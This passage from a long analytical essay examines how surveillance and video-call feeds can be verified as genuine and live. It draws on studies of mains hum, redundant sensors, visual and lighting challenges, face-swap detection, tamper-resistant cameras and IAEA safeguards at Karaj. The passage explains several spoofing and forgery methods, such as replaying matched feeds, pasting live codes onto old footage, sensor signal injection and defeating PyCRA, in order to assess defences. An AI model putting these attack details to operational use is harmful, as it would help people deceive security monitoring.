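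Flicker doesn't show that a video is genuine either. In *Frame Rate, Not the Grid* (2026), Wyton and Rehman found that the strength of the flicker separated real clips from generated ones with an AUC of 0.509, which is no better than guessing. Short clips can also appear to come from the wrong grid. At 25 frames per second, four times the frame rate is 100 hertz, the rate at which lamps flicker on a 50-hertz grid. At 24 or 30 frames per second, a multiple of the frame rate falls at 120 hertz, which suggests a 60-hertz grid. In all 346 clips at such frame rates, the apparent grid was the one the frame rate predicted.

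A verifier therefore needs an independent record of the grid's frequency for the right region and time. These records are public for the United Kingdom and continental Europe but not for China. A control room can record the frequency itself from a wall socket.

An attacker can do the same, because anyone connected to the same grid can measure the current drift. The drift is unpredictable but not secret. Wyton and Rehman exclude an attacker who adds genuine hum from the right time and place to false footage. Checking the hum can catch an attacker who replays old sound without considering the hum, but a guard should not rely on it against one who knows about the check and controls the feed.

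### When two channels fail together

All these comparisons work only if the attacker does not control the second channel. If an attacker has a 1% chance of compromising each of two channels, and the two events are independent, the chance of compromising both is 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000.

Suppose each channel has a 0.01 probability of being compromised, and a tenth of those compromises affect both channels at once, for example because the two share a password. The probability of such a common-cause failure is 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001. The other nine tenths are still independent and add 0.009 × 0.009 = 0.000081. The total is 0.001081, about 11 times the 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 for fully independent channels.

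For n channels, each with a probability p of compromise and a fraction β of compromises that affect all of them, the probability that all fail together is approximately

βp + ((1 − β)p)<sup>n</sup>

| Share of compromises that affect all channels | Two channels fail together | Three channels fail together |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 5,050 | 1 in 9,904 |
| 10% | 1 in 925 | 1 in 999 |
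| 50% | 1 in 199 | 1 in 200 |

When a tenth of compromises affect every channel, adding a third channel hardly reduces the chance that all of them fail together. The owner would gain much more by giving the two existing channels different passwords. If this cut the share of common compromises from 10% to 1%, a joint failure would be less than a fifth as likely.

These percentages are only illustrative, and a deliberate attacker is a bigger problem than chance. Someone who knows that the verifier compares two feeds will look for whatever the feeds have in common. The counting rules have the same weakness: a majority vote among five sensors can overrule two false ones, but if all five send their readings through one compromised computer, the attacker controls every reading.

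### Objects that fool a camera and a lidar

The best evidence that very different sensors can fail together comes from self-driving cars. Many combine cameras with lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. A sticker can change what a camera detects without affecting the shape the lidar measures, and a laser aimed at the lidar may not fool the camera. Engineers therefore assumed that at least one sensor would usually be right.

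Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) tested this assumption in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* with specially shaped objects, such as a traffic cone that looked slightly worn. They used two open-source driving systems and three kinds of object, each in 100 recorded road scenes. The software failed to detect the object from the combined camera and lidar data in over 90% of cases. In a miniature physical test, printed objects went undetected by both sensors in 85% to 90% of 20 positions. A simulated car hit the altered cone in all 100 runs and never hit an ordinary one.

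The attackers in this study had full knowledge of the software. But objects designed for one system also worked against others about 75% of the time, so keeping the software secret would offer only limited protection. *Agent-OBJ* (2026) describes objects that fool combined camera and lidar systems when the attacker sees only the software's confidence scores. Adding a third kind of sensor doesn't guarantee safety either. *Navigating Threats* (2024), a survey of attacks on lidar, describes an attack in which a single type of object fooled lidar, camera and radar together.

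The sensors worked properly in the experiment by Cao and colleagues. The cone was in the camera picture and reflected the laser pulses, but the recognition software missed it in the data from both sensors. A guard who looked at the picture would probably have seen it, so the result is more worrying for a robot that monitors itself than for a person who compares two views. It also shows that an attacker doesn't need access to either feed when one object in the scene can affect both.

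*Agent-OBJ* notes that an attack on one sensor can carry over to a system that merges several sensors into a single answer. A verifier who keeps the two results separate can see that they differ, though this wouldn't have helped against objects that both systems missed.

### Different physics and separate administration

Defenders of redundancy can reply that cameras and lidar are not very independent. Both rely on light from an object's surface, and both usually pass their data to neural networks. Wi-Fi signals pass around and partly through objects, and an encoder measures a joint from inside the robot. It should be harder to find one object that fools both a camera and an encoder than one that fools a camera and lidar. Even with cameras and lidar, according to *Agent-OBJ*, attacking both is harder than attacking one.

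This is a good defense against an attacker who controls only the scene, but it doesn't help against one who controls the network, who can replay two recordings as easily as one, even if they come from different kinds of sensor. If an attacker records the video and the Wi-Fi data from the same quiet minute and replays them together, they will match and pass the checks in SurFi and Secure-Pose. Lakshmanan and colleagues assume that this cannot happen because they knew of no such attack in 2019. Huang and colleagues argue that it is extremely difficult to imitate a Wi-Fi signal to suit a given video, but an attacker with a matching recording doesn't have to imitate one. Aftabi and colleagues similarly assume that nobody can tamper with their overhead camera.

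Separate administration is a better defence against this attacker. The owner can put the Wi-Fi receiver on its own network, buy it from a different manufacturer and give its password to different staff. An attacker would then need to break into both systems and start both replays at the same moment. This should lower the shared part of the risk, but the studies of Wi-Fi, joint readings and mains hum all assume that the second channel is independent, so they don't measure the reduction.

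Who controls the sensors may matter as much as which sensors are used. Eddie Tipton, who rigged the lottery draws, was the association's security director. A second camera under his control would have given investigators little reason to trust the first.

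## Can a forger answer the challenge in time?

A verifier without a trustworthy second channel can still send a challenge, but an attacker who controls the feed can usually see it too. The code on the screen outside the vault proves that the video is fresh only if nobody can read the code from the live picture, add it convincingly to false footage, and deliver the result before the verifier's deadline.

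Michael and colleagues hide their challenge in the lighting, which makes it hard to read for a forger who lacks the code. A QR code, a request to turn one's head and a sudden silence from a wheel sensor are not hidden, so they work only if the forger cannot respond in time.

### The forger's delay and the verifier's deadline

Suppose genuine video of the code takes between 0.30 and 0.45 seconds to reach the verifier, depending on how busy the network is. To avoid false alarms, the verifier accepts any picture that arrives within 0.50 seconds. When the network is fast, this leaves a forger 0.20 seconds to work in. The challenge therefore proves freshness only if

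F > D − h

where F is the time that forging adds, D is the deadline, and h is the shortest delay of a genuine feed.

If the verifier sets the deadline D below 0.45 seconds, they will reject some genuine video. Even at 0.45 seconds, the forger still has 0.15 seconds, which is the normal variation in the network, so a steadier connection helps the verifier more than a faster one. The verifier can also record when each picture arrives and read the code afterwards, so that slow reading software doesn't lengthen the deadline.

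A forger can gain time by learning the challenge early. Valente and Cárdenas consider an attacker who has access to the connection between the verifier and the screen and could therefore start work before the code appears.

According to *Message Time of Arrival Codes* (2019), an attacker who relays a radio signal can manipulate its strength and phase but can't shorten its travel time, because nothing travels faster than light. If a device answers a radio challenge within 100 nanoseconds, it is at most 15 metres away, since the signal has to travel there and back. Video is too slow for this kind of proof, because light could reach a forger 5,000 kilometres away and return in the 33 milliseconds between two frames. A verifier who sends a visual challenge therefore has to rely on the forgery being difficult to make.

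### A live code on old footage

The strongest attacker that Valente and Cárdenas consider pastes the current code onto old footage, which triggers neither alarm rule. The correct code may even make the guards trust the old footage more.

Valente and Cárdenas proposed passive detection as a second check for this case. They applied error level analysis, which looks for uneven compression, to one genuine frame and one with a pasted code. The pasted area showed up in a clearly different tone. This is only a demonstration, because one pair of frames is too few to estimate a detection rate or false alarm rate, and they left an automatic version for later. They also suggested looking for sudden changes in lighting or object positions between successive frames.

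They knew that other software can hide the traces of editing, but argued that it needs a lot of computing power and might not finish in time. Their verifier waited one second between sending a challenge and checking the picture, and they expected to shorten this wait. In 2015 it was reasonable to hope that a forger would be too slow, but they did not time one, and wrote only that it was "not clear" whether a forger could finish.

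The follow-up paper, *Improving the security of visual challenges*, presents new algorithms to detect such forgeries and adds challenges that use infrared LEDs and coloured light bulbs. It reports that the system withstood a range of attackers, including some who tried to hide their editing.

Coloured bulbs probably make forgery harder because they change the whole picture. A forger has to recolour every wall and shadow in the old footage to match, rather than edit one small square. As with the coded lamps, forgery is easiest in an empty corridor, where an attacker could prepare much of the work in advance.

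### Faster forgers since 2015

The best evidence on the speed of live forgery comes from face-swap programs, which replace a caller's face with someone else's during a video call. Mittal, Hegde and Memon (2022) measured DeepFaceLab, a widely used one, in *GOTCHA*. It took more than 800 milliseconds per frame (1.2 frames per second) on an ordinary processor and about 43 milliseconds per frame (23.5 frames per second) with a consumer graphics card. *Deepfake CAPTCHA* (2023) reports a live face swap at 35 frames per second, with hardly any visible distortion while the face pointed straight ahead.

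Pasting a code should be easier than swapping a face, because the code is flat and stays in one place, while a face moves and changes shape. A face-swap program also has to blend the edges of the new face into the old picture and match its colours, much as a forger would to disguise a pasted code. At 43 milliseconds per frame, a forger would have enough time for this work in a 0.20-second window, and far more than enough in one second.

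The total delay, however, is longer than the time per frame. A program may work on several frames at once and still deliver each one late, and moving the picture between programs also takes time. In live tests reported in October 2026, Firc and colleagues found that callers with a swapped face took a median of 1.0 seconds longer to complete a gesture than the same people did with their own face. A strict one-second deadline might therefore have caught some of these attacks. But the tests used publicly available programs on a consumer graphics card, and a forger who cared about speed could probably do better.

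We can therefore no longer assume that forgers are too slow to defeat a visible code. A forger can now plausibly produce a false picture in time, and does not need a video generator, because old footage of the corridor is already realistic. It is less certain that the forger could also hide every trace of editing before the deadline. But a control room cannot rely on finding those traces, because passive detectors miss many forgeries when the false alarm rate has to be low.

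### Microseconds in a medical sensor

PyCRA turns off an active sensor's signal at random moments and checks whether the sensor still receives one. It also relies on the attacker responding too slowly, but the time available is much shorter. Because the sensor measures at regular intervals, an attacker who reacts between two measurements goes undetected.

Shin, Son and colleagues (2016) showed in *Sampling Race* that an attacker can answer the challenge in time, first by theoretical analysis and then on a medical drop counter. The counter is part of a commercial infusion pump and uses infrared light to count the drops that flow to a patient. The researchers built PyCRA's check into the counter and bypassed the check with a cheap microcontroller and a few simple components.

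In *Sampling Race*, the attacker's delay was as short as 2.8 microseconds. A sensor that takes 200,000 measurements per second, a rate from the original PyCRA work, has 5 microseconds between them, so the attacker has 2.2 microseconds to spare. The confusion phase, in which the sensor restarts with a weak signal to slow the attacker down, did not prevent the attack either.

A faster sensor would help for a while. It would have to take more than about 357,000 measurements per second to keep the interval between them under 2.8 microseconds, and the attacker could then buy faster parts. Shoukry and colleagues are right that no attacker can react with zero delay, but the delay protects the sensor only if it is longer than the interval between measurements. A manufacturer would also have to equip every pump, while the attacker needs only one device.

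The result is weaker evidence against PyCRA on the wheel sensor that Shoukry and colleagues tested, because an attacker's magnetic coil takes much longer to switch off than an infrared LED. The drop counter experiment disproves the claim that PyCRA protects active sensors in general, but it doesn't show that an attacker could defeat PyCRA on a car wheel with the coils that existed at the time.

Shin and colleagues concluded that no effective defence against spoofing worked for all active sensors, and that each kind of sensor would need its own. They suggested two remedies:

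- **Sensors of several types.** The system then needs a way to combine their measurements, which Shin and colleagues left for future work.
- **Shielding.** A tight cover around the sensor and the thing it measures keeps outside signals away. This could suit a drop counter, but a car radar has to look out at the road.

### Gestures on a video call

A live face swap can follow an unexpected instruction, unlike a recording. If a bank employee asks the caller to turn left, the impostor turns left and the false face turns too. Checking that the caller obeyed is not enough, and Firc and colleagues cite attacks on commercial services that relied on movement alone. A gesture is still useful because the program may draw it badly, leaving errors in the picture for the verifier to look for.

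Mittal and colleagues were among the first to test this systematically. They require a challenge to be something a person can do during a call, to spoil a live deepfake, and to have details that the verifier can vary at random. The verifier might ask the caller to turn their head 45 degrees to the left and 30 degrees down. The kinds of challenge don't have to be secret, since the researchers assume that the deepfake program will fail to draw the response correctly even if the forger knows what to expect.

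In one study, researchers recorded 47 people performing eight challenges and produced 56,247 short genuine and fake videos. The AUC was 0.886 for human judges and 0.801 for an automatic score. *Deepfake CAPTCHA* suggests a wider range of tasks, such as folding a shirt, pouring water or pressing on the face, but reports only preliminary results for video.

These experiments used the face-swap programs of 2022 and 2023, so their scores are now mainly of historical interest. Firc and colleagues tested two newer attack set-ups in 108 live sessions. Six volunteers appeared as themselves in some sessions and used the programs DeepFaceLive or FaceFusion to appear as 24 other people in the rest. In each session, the volunteer sat still for two seconds, then made five to nine gestures in random order. A passive detector that had not been trained on output from either program scored the pictures.

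The detector's AUC rose from 0.878 at rest to 0.988 over all the gestures in a session. Part of this improvement may come from the amount of video, because the detector had only two seconds of stillness but several gestures to average. A longer period of sitting still would have shown how much the movement itself contributed. The results for single kinds of gesture suggest a smaller benefit:

| What the caller did | AUC against DeepFaceLive | AUC against FaceFusion |
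|---|---|---|
| Sat still | 0.847 | 0.910 |
| Changed expression | 0.871 | 0.924 |
| Turned or leaned the head | 0.927 | 0.943 |
| Covered part of the face | 0.882 | 0.840 |
| Combined two actions | 0.932 | 0.867 |

Turning the head had the highest AUC against FaceFusion and nearly the highest against DeepFaceLive. But the test included only six people, all from the same broad ethnic group, and most of the differences are too uncertain to rank the gestures. Covering the face made FaceFusion harder to detect than sitting still did, and this was the only one of eight changes whose 95% confidence interval excluded zero. If none of the gestures had any real effect and the eight comparisons were independent, at least one interval would still exclude zero about a third of the time, so even this result needs repeating.

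The researchers had switched on an optional FaceFusion setting that recognises a hand in front of the face and leaves it in the picture, which is a plausible explanation. They did not run the same test with the setting off, so they can't be sure that it was the cause. Covering the face was one of the standard challenges for earlier programs, so a bank that chose its gestures in 2022 and never tested them again might now be asking for one that helps the impostor.

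Chen and Xu predict that a convincing robot face would pass gesture challenges. They predict it would also pass SFake, which makes the caller's phone vibrate and checks whether the face blurs correctly. Neither prediction has experimental support yet.

### Delay as evidence

The delay a face swap adds can itself reveal an attack. The median time to complete a gesture was 3.1 seconds in genuine sessions, 3.6 seconds with FaceFusion and 4.0 seconds with DeepFaceLive. All six volunteers were slower with a false face, by 0.2 to 1.6 seconds. Using only the average delay in a session, Firc and colleagues detected attacks with an AUC of 0.732.

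That is too low for a deadline to work alone. A limit of 3.1 seconds would reject half of all genuine gestures, while a limit of 4.0 seconds would accept half of those made with DeepFaceLive. People's reaction times vary so much that an impostor's extra delay can go unnoticed, as it can on an unsteady network. Averaging over several gestures helps, since a single gesture gave an AUC of only 0.653.

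Delay may be most useful for gestures where the image shows the fewest signs of forgery. Covering the face produced the strongest timing signal of any gesture, with an AUC of 0.800. A verifier who checks both the delay and the image could therefore still get evidence from a gesture that FaceFusion draws well.

The measured delay comes from the whole set-up, including the software that fed the false picture into the call, which the genuine sessions did not use. An honest customer with a slow computer might look like an impostor. The researchers also discarded sessions that timed out and did not record how many, so the true difference may be larger or smaller than reported. They recommend that each organisation first measure normal delays on its own system.

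### Light from the screen and the direction of gaze

A caller's reaction time doesn't matter if the challenge is a change of light. Gerstner and Farid (2022), in *Detecting Real-Time Deep-Fake Videos Using Active Illumination*, use the caller's screen as the light source. The verifier changes the screen's brightness or colour, and software checks whether the light on the caller's face changes as expected. That light changes at once, so in principle the deadline can be much stricter than for a gesture.

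Daylight, the layout of the room and make-up can all distort the result. Some face-swap programs also adjust the false face to match the colour of the forehead and neck, which Mittal and colleagues describe as a way to correct differences in complexion. This adjustment might also transfer some of the screen's light to the false face. If so, the way the light falls across the nose and cheeks would be better evidence than a change in overall colour.

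*Building Secure and Engaging Video Communication by Using Monitor Illumination* (Choi, Leung and colleagues, 2024) uses a neural network to compare the light from whatever is on the screen with the light on the caller's face, so it needs no special patterns. This is less intrusive, but the verifier no longer controls the challenge. If the screen shows a white document for ten minutes, the light hardly changes and there is little to compare.

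A caller's gaze is another response that nobody has to request. People look at the other person's face more when listening than when speaking. Kohler, Vijaykumar and Imtiaz (2025), in *DeepFake Detection in Dyadic Video Calls using Point of Gaze Tracking*, tested whether a face swap disturbs this pattern. They recorded 47 people in conversations of about 11 minutes and made two fake versions of each recording, one with DeepFaceLive and one with FaceShifter. Software estimated where on the screen each caller was looking, and a neural network compared this with the position of the other person's face and who was speaking.

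The network was right 82% of the time, but always answering "fake" would have been right 67% of the time, because there were two fakes for every genuine recording. Accuracy depended heavily on the program used to make the fakes. It was 99% with FaceShifter alone, which works from a single photograph and often gives the face a lifeless stare. With DeepFaceLive alone it was 73%, where guessing would give 50%.

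The test needs about a minute of video for its first verdict. Combining ten overlapping verdicts takes almost another minute and raised accuracy against DeepFaceLive by only 2.4 percentage points. The estimated point of gaze was typically wrong by about four centimetres, and the slightest glare on glasses made it useless. Kohler and colleagues warn that the network might mistake people for deepfakes if they have a squint or if their gaze differs for social reasons. A bank could reasonably ask another question if a customer's gaze seems odd, but it shouldn't reject the customer because of it.

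### A password agreed offline

Two people can also agree on a password in advance, either in person or over a channel the attacker can't read. During a suspicious call, one asks for the password and the other gives it. This check doesn't require the caller to move or hold up an object, so better face-swap programs don't help an impostor who doesn't know the password.

A correct password is evidence of who is speaking, because the caller must know a secret, but it is not evidence that the picture is unaltered. The real finance director could give the correct password while software altered the documents on the desk, and the call would pass. A gesture test has the opposite limitation, because any stranger can pass it with their own face. Mittal and colleagues draw the same distinction, noting that their challenges need no earlier contact with the caller, whereas a password works only for someone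 who has already registered it.

| Who is on the call | Gesture test | Password |
|---|---|---|
| An impostor with a swapped face who doesn't know the password | Depends on the program | Fails |
| An impostor with a swapped face and a stolen password | Depends on the program | Passes |
| A stranger with their own face | Passes | Fails |
| The right person in an altered picture | May pass if the face is genuine | Passes |

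The difference matters most when the person being impersonated is helping the impersonator. In a job interview, a candidate may want a more skilled friend to appear under the candidate's name. The candidate will share any password and can supply plenty of photographs to improve the face swap. The employer therefore can't rely on a password and has to examine the picture or meet the candidate in person.

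Passwords can also leak, and anyone who overhears one can use it later, so each should be used for only one call. One-time codes from a phone prevent this reuse, but Xavier (2025) acknowledges in *The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust* that fraudsters can trick the owner into revealing a code while it is still valid. A code that lasts 30 seconds leaves ample time to do this by phone.

Xavier recommends confirming any sensitive request over a separate channel, such as by calling a phone number already on file. This advice comes from established security practice, not an experiment, but it fits the Arup fraud well. The employee in Hong Kong could have called the finance director back before sending the money, without having to judge whether anyone's face looked real.

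## What remains when the hardware or the verifier is compromised?

Calling the finance director back works only if the phone number on file is still correct. If an attacker has changed it, the attacker will answer. Every other check also relies on a component it assumes is sound, called its root of trust, and gives no warning when an attacker controls that component.

Advocates of the four answers disagree about which component is safest to trust. Those who favour signing trust a small chip beside the sensor, because engineers can keep it simple and seal it. Valente and Cárdenas trust the verifier's computer, which can be kept in a guarded control room while the camera hangs in a corridor. Lakshmanan and colleagues trust a second sensor that the attacker has not reached. Passive detection needs no trustworthy hardware at the scene, but it relies on forgers leaving traces and on an uncompromised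 computer to find them.

### Cameras that someone has moved or covered

An attacker can make a camera show the wrong thing without touching its electronics, by turning it, covering it or putting a picture in front of it. Nuclear inspectors call this "before the lens" tampering. In a 2014 Sandia paper, *Authentication Approaches for Standoff Video Surveillance*, Baldwin, Sickafoose and colleagues point out that a signature does not reveal such tampering, because signing starts at the camera.

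A screen of random codes reveals most tampering of this kind, because the tampered picture lacks the current code. But an attacker could turn the camera just enough to move the vault door out of view while keeping the screen in view. The verifier could catch this by also checking that the code stays in the same part of the picture. If a camera covers 90 degrees with 1,920 pixels, turning it by one degree moves the code by roughly 20 pixels.

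A second camera can also help. Baldwin and colleagues suggest placing each camera in view of another, so that anyone who reaches for one appears in the other's picture. PNNL, a US national laboratory, recommends at least two cameras at the stations where an enrichment plant connects and removes uranium cylinders, in case one fails, loses its view or gets knocked out of position.

Software can look for a moved camera in the video itself. In *Physical Integrity Attack Detection of Surveillance Camera with Deep Learning*, Pan trained a neural network to reconstruct a missing frame from the frames around it. The software then compares the reconstruction with the real frame:

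e = (1/p) Σ (x̂<sub>i</sub> − x<sub>i</sub>)²

Here p is the number of pixels, x̂<sub>i</sub> is the reconstructed brightness of a pixel and x<sub>i</sub> its real brightness. If ordinary noise makes every pixel differ by two levels, e is 4. If someone shifts the camera and a quarter of the pixels change by 40 levels, those pixels alone raise e to 400.

Pan used footage from two cameras on moving trains, where passengers walk about and the view through the windows keeps changing. The test contained 20 simulated attacks of each kind and 7,833 normal samples.

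| Simulated attack | Attacks caught, out of 20 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Covering the camera | 20 | 1 |
| Zooming in | 20 | 1 |
| Shifting the view | 19 | 2 |
| Blurring the focus | 10 | 7 |

A network that predicted each frame only from earlier ones caught 18 of the 20 blurred views, so it may be worth running both. If the software checked a camera every three seconds, two false alarms in 7,833 samples would mean about seven a day, which a control room could probably handle.

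Pan simulated the attacks by editing recorded footage and did not test a camera that is turned very slowly. The method also fails if an attacker starts looping the video before touching the camera, because the looped footage doesn't show the camera moving. It is therefore most useful on a signed feed, where the signature stops an attacker on the network from looping the video and the software detects camera movement, which the signature does not.

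### Shining a light into the scene

Radiation can damage cameras and screens in a hot cell, a shielded room for handling highly radioactive material. Baldwin and colleagues therefore proposed keeping the camera outside and using mirrors to bring the picture out through a pipe. But an attacker who breaks into the pipe can substitute another picture before the light reaches the image sensor.

Baldwin, Sweatt and Thomas describe two ways to test such a system with a light the inspector controls in *Standoff Video Surveillance for High Radiation Applications*. The inspector can add the light to the picture at the far end of the pipe. If it appears in the video at the right moments, nobody has replaced the picture inside the pipe. This makes the system as trustworthy as an ordinary signing camera, but a photograph placed in front of the far end would still pass this test. The inspector can instead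 shine the light onto the scene and look for its reflection, which also tests what is in front of the pipe.

The Sandia researchers built a version with a two-metre gap and LEDs of four wavelengths. People could see the blue spot that one LED made on a toolbox, even in a brightly lit room. An inspector could change the colour at random or switch the light on and off, and software could find the spot by comparing successive pictures. The researchers had not yet automated this comparison and gave no detection rates.

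The spot-of-light test may also be easier to fool than the researchers suggest. The light goes out along much the same path as the picture comes in, so it would also make a spot on a photograph held in front of the pipe. The verifier would have to notice that the spot was the wrong size or brightness for an object several metres away. The researchers mention that shadows and reflective surfaces could make the test more demanding, but they did not try this. A screen in the room avoids the problem because a photograph would hide the screen, but somebody has to install and maintain it.

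### Interference with the image sensor

The wires between an image sensor and its processor can pick up radio waves like an antenna, so a nearby attacker can corrupt the picture before it reaches the processor. Zhang, Cheung and colleagues (2024) stress in *A Simulation Framework for Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors* that the attacker doesn't have to modify the camera's hardware or software.

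The known effects are mostly crude. *Rainbow Artifacts from Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors* (2025) describes false colours, and *Lightweight Detection of Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors* (2026) describes noisy pixels and coloured strips. A guard would probably take these for a fault, but they can mislead software that recognises objects. Manipulating what the picture shows would be much more dangerous, and according to *Lightweight Detection*, an attacker who also knows the data format may be able to do it.

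Collecting examples of the attack requires special equipment, so Zhang and colleagues wrote a program that simulates the attack. They found the simulated pictures statistically indistinguishable from those of real attacks. Developers can therefore test their recognition software without the equipment.

A signature reveals the interference only if the camera signs the image before the interference alters it. A camera that signs after processing would sign the coloured strips along with the rest of the picture. If the image sensor signs its own pixels, as in Apple's design, the interference changes them after signing and the signature no longer matches. The attacker can still make the video unusable by corrupting every frame, but the verifier will detect that something is wrong.

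A random code helps less against this interference. If the strips cross the code, the software can't read it, and the verifier adds one to its counter, as it would for a reflection. If the strips miss the code, the check passes. A second sensor should reveal the interference unless it is close enough to be affected too.

Laser light pointed at the lens reaches the image sensor before the camera produces any data, so even the earliest possible signature would be valid. The light can push pixels to their maximum brightness, at which point they can't record a printed code or the flicker of a coded lamp. An attacker might use this to hide one doorway while leaving the screen of codes readable. A second camera at another angle would probably still record the doorway.

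### Modified camera modules and implanted chips

An attacker with enough time can replace part of the camera or add a chip to its wiring. The chip could freeze or loop the picture, as Heffner did with software, and reinstalling the camera's software would not remove it. Secure boot would not detect the chip, because the camera's programs would be unaltered.

If the image sensor signs its own pixels, a chip that an attacker adds to the wires behind it can only produce frames with invalid signatures. If the attacker replaces the whole sensor, the new one lacks the key, so the verifier receives an unknown signature or none. The dangerous attack is to modify the sensor so that it feeds false values to the signing circuit, because the circuit then signs them as genuine.

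A random code would expose an implanted chip that plays old footage, wherever the chip is. However, a chip with enough computing power could paste the live code onto the footage. A second sensor is better protected, because the attacker would have to modify that device as well.

These conclusions come from reasoning about the path the data takes. Valente and Cárdenas did not test an implanted chip, nor did Lakshmanan and colleagues. Gandhi and colleagues assumed that their attacker lacked the time to rewire a robot.

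### A compromised screen or lamp

An attacker who controls only the screen that displays the codes gains little. The verifier checks the video for one particular string, so a wrong string on the screen raises an alarm. Repeated false alarms can still help the attacker if they lead the guards to switch the system off.

An attacker who controls both the screen and the feed learns each code as soon as it arrives. How much this helps depends on how early the verifier sends the codes. If it sends each one just before the screen has to show it, the attacker has a fraction of a second to prepare false footage. If it loads a day's codes every morning, the attacker has hours. Encrypting the connection hides the codes from someone on the network, but not from an attacker who controls the screen.

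The attacker can also move the equipment instead of altering the video. If someone sets up the camera and the screen in the same positions in an identical empty corridor, the camera sends an unaltered, live picture with the right code, but of the wrong corridor. Copying each code onto a second screen in the other corridor would have the same effect. The code shows only that the camera can see the current string, not where the string is. Bolting the screen to the wall and sealing it prevents the first version of this attack but not the second. Coded lamps have the same weakness, since an attacker could copy their flicker in another room.

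### Predictable and leaked codes

A random code protects the feed only if nobody can predict it. Even a long code can be guessed if the program that generates it starts with little randomness. For example, a program that derives all its codes from a 32-bit starting number can produce only about 4.3 billion different sequences, and a computer can try them all.

A dishonest insider could weaken the program, as Tipton did with the lottery. If someone limited a verifier to 300 strings, and the screen showed one every three seconds, an attacker could record about 98% of them in an hour. After that, almost any challenge would match a saved picture. The guards wouldn't notice, because every string would still look random.

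Leaks are a bigger problem for coded lamps than for signatures. With signatures, the verifier can safely publish the public key, but a lighting code has no equivalent that is safe to publish. Any analyst, broadcaster or court expert who receives the code to check a video could also use it to make a better forgery. Michael and colleagues leave this problem open in *Noise-Coded Illumination*.

An organiser could release only the few seconds of code that cover a disputed clip, provided they do not help anyone predict the rest. Anyone could then check the clip, but forgers could also use those seconds of code from then on. The organiser could instead let one laboratory do all the checking, but the public would have to trust that laboratory.

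### A compromised verifier

An attacker who controls the verifier can make it approve any feed, whichever method it uses. Smaller changes can be just as effective, such as adding a false camera's key to a signing system's list of accepted keys or slightly raising a passive detector's alarm threshold.

For stored footage, the record of past challenges matters as much as the footage. The verifier signs each entry, but an attacker who steals its signing key can write a new record to match false footage. The owner can limit this by sending a hash of the record to another organisation every hour. The attacker could still forge future entries, but changing any that were already hashed would cause a mismatch.

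The owner can also run two verifiers with different administrators, or occasionally replay old footage to see whether the alarm sounds. This drill would catch a verifier that always approves, but would miss one that wrongly approves footage only from a particular camera on a particular night.

### A shared secret or an untouched Wi-Fi channel

Lakshmanan and colleagues object that challenges such as LEDs blinking in a set pattern give an attacker a new secret to steal. This is a strong objection to coded lamps, and to secret robot movements that the motor and a distant verifier both have to know. It is weaker against random codes on a screen, because each code is secret only until it appears and is useless to steal afterward.

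Their alternative, SurFi, needs a secret key too. The Wi-Fi receiver has to send its measurements to the verifier, and an attacker on the network could replace them unless the receiver uses a key to authenticate them. SurFi also depends on nobody replaying those measurements.

Lakshmanan and colleagues also concede that an intruder could defeat SurFi without touching the Wi-Fi, by copying the movements of the people in the looped video. They consider this very difficult, because small timing differences would be detectable and the intruder would have to match the timing over several movements. If the loop shows an empty room, the intruder could not move at all without risking detection.

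Trusting that a channel is untouched is therefore the same kind of assumption as trusting that a secret hasn't been stolen. But an owner who fears that a code has leaked can replace it within seconds, while one who suspects the Wi-Fi receiver has to inspect it. A shop that already has Wi-Fi and no guarded control room may still find SurFi's assumption easier to accept. For a vault, I expect most owners to prefer a screen, because the verifier is one machine they can lock away.

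### Cameras for nuclear inspectors

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, has worked in compromised surroundings for decades. Its cameras stand in buildings that belong to the country under inspection, which also controls the doors and the electricity. *Containment and Surveillance* (2021) gives three months as an example of how long a device must work without an inspector present.

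*Surveying safeguarded material 24/7* (Fournier, 2016) reports that the agency had more than 1,400 cameras around the world by 2016. Its current design, the Next Generation Surveillance System, keeps the image sensor, main electronics and secret keys together in a protected core that reacts to tampering. *The NGSS, an Overview and Discussion* (Sandia National Laboratories, 2012) reports that the camera signs and encrypts each picture internally, and that its housing can destroy the keys. Someone who opens the camera to reach the image sensor should therefore be unable to sign false pictures.

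The inspectorate issues the cameras' certificates itself, so it also decides which keys are valid. A country therefore cannot install its own camera and have the inspectors' software accept it. To guard against faults, the system stores pictures on a card in the camera and on several devices in a sealed rack, and both the camera and the rack have batteries.

The agency does not need continuous video. Fournier reports that the cameras take pictures at intervals ranging from one second to ten minutes or more. An intruder could easily cross a room unseen between pictures taken ten minutes apart. But in a storage hall, moving the material requires a crane, which takes long enough to show up in the pictures.

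Other instruments supply independent evidence. Electronic seals send pulses of light through a loop of optical fibre and record the time when someone opens the loop, and they can trigger a camera. Radiation detectors measure what a camera cannot see, and inspectors use the pictures to find out why a reading changed. A false picture of an undisturbed hall would therefore have to match the seal records and the radiation readings.

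According to Baldwin and colleagues, every approach to authenticating safeguards video as of 2014 started at the camera, so none could detect a photograph placed in front of the lens. Inspectors also have to trust whoever built the camera, because a sealed housing also protects any malicious chip the builder put inside. *Next Generation Surveillance System (NGSS)* (2014) notes that the agency's purchasing rules required independent third-party assessments.

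### What happened to the cameras at Karaj

The system's limits became clear after an attack in June 2021 damaged a workshop in Karaj, Iran, that made parts for uranium centrifuges. When Iran let inspectors see the four cameras from the workshop on 4 September, one was in pieces, another was severely damaged and two looked intact, as Bloomberg (2021) reported from an IAEA document. The destroyed camera's recording unit and storage medium were missing.

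Iran said sabotage had destroyed the records. It also suggested that a foreign power might have hacked the cameras to carry out the attack. The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, called this absurd and said the cameras "cannot be tampered with", according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran, IAEA Resolve Access Dispute*.

Grossi's claim is stronger than the design supports, because the housing is meant to reveal tampering, not to make it impossible. The IAEA's *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (2026) asks for outside help to detect breaches of the agency's unattended equipment quickly and to assess how vulnerable that equipment is to new technology. Still, there was no public evidence for Iran's suggestion, and a camera's signature could not have settled the matter because the recording was gone.

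Iran and the IAEA had agreed that inspectors could replace the cameras' storage media and keep them in Iran under both sides' seals, so that neither could open them without the other noticing. From 20 to 22 September, Iran allowed this everywhere except at Karaj. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2021) records that Iran refused to let inspectors in when they arrived there on 26 September. The agency could therefore not install new cameras or confirm that production had not resumed.

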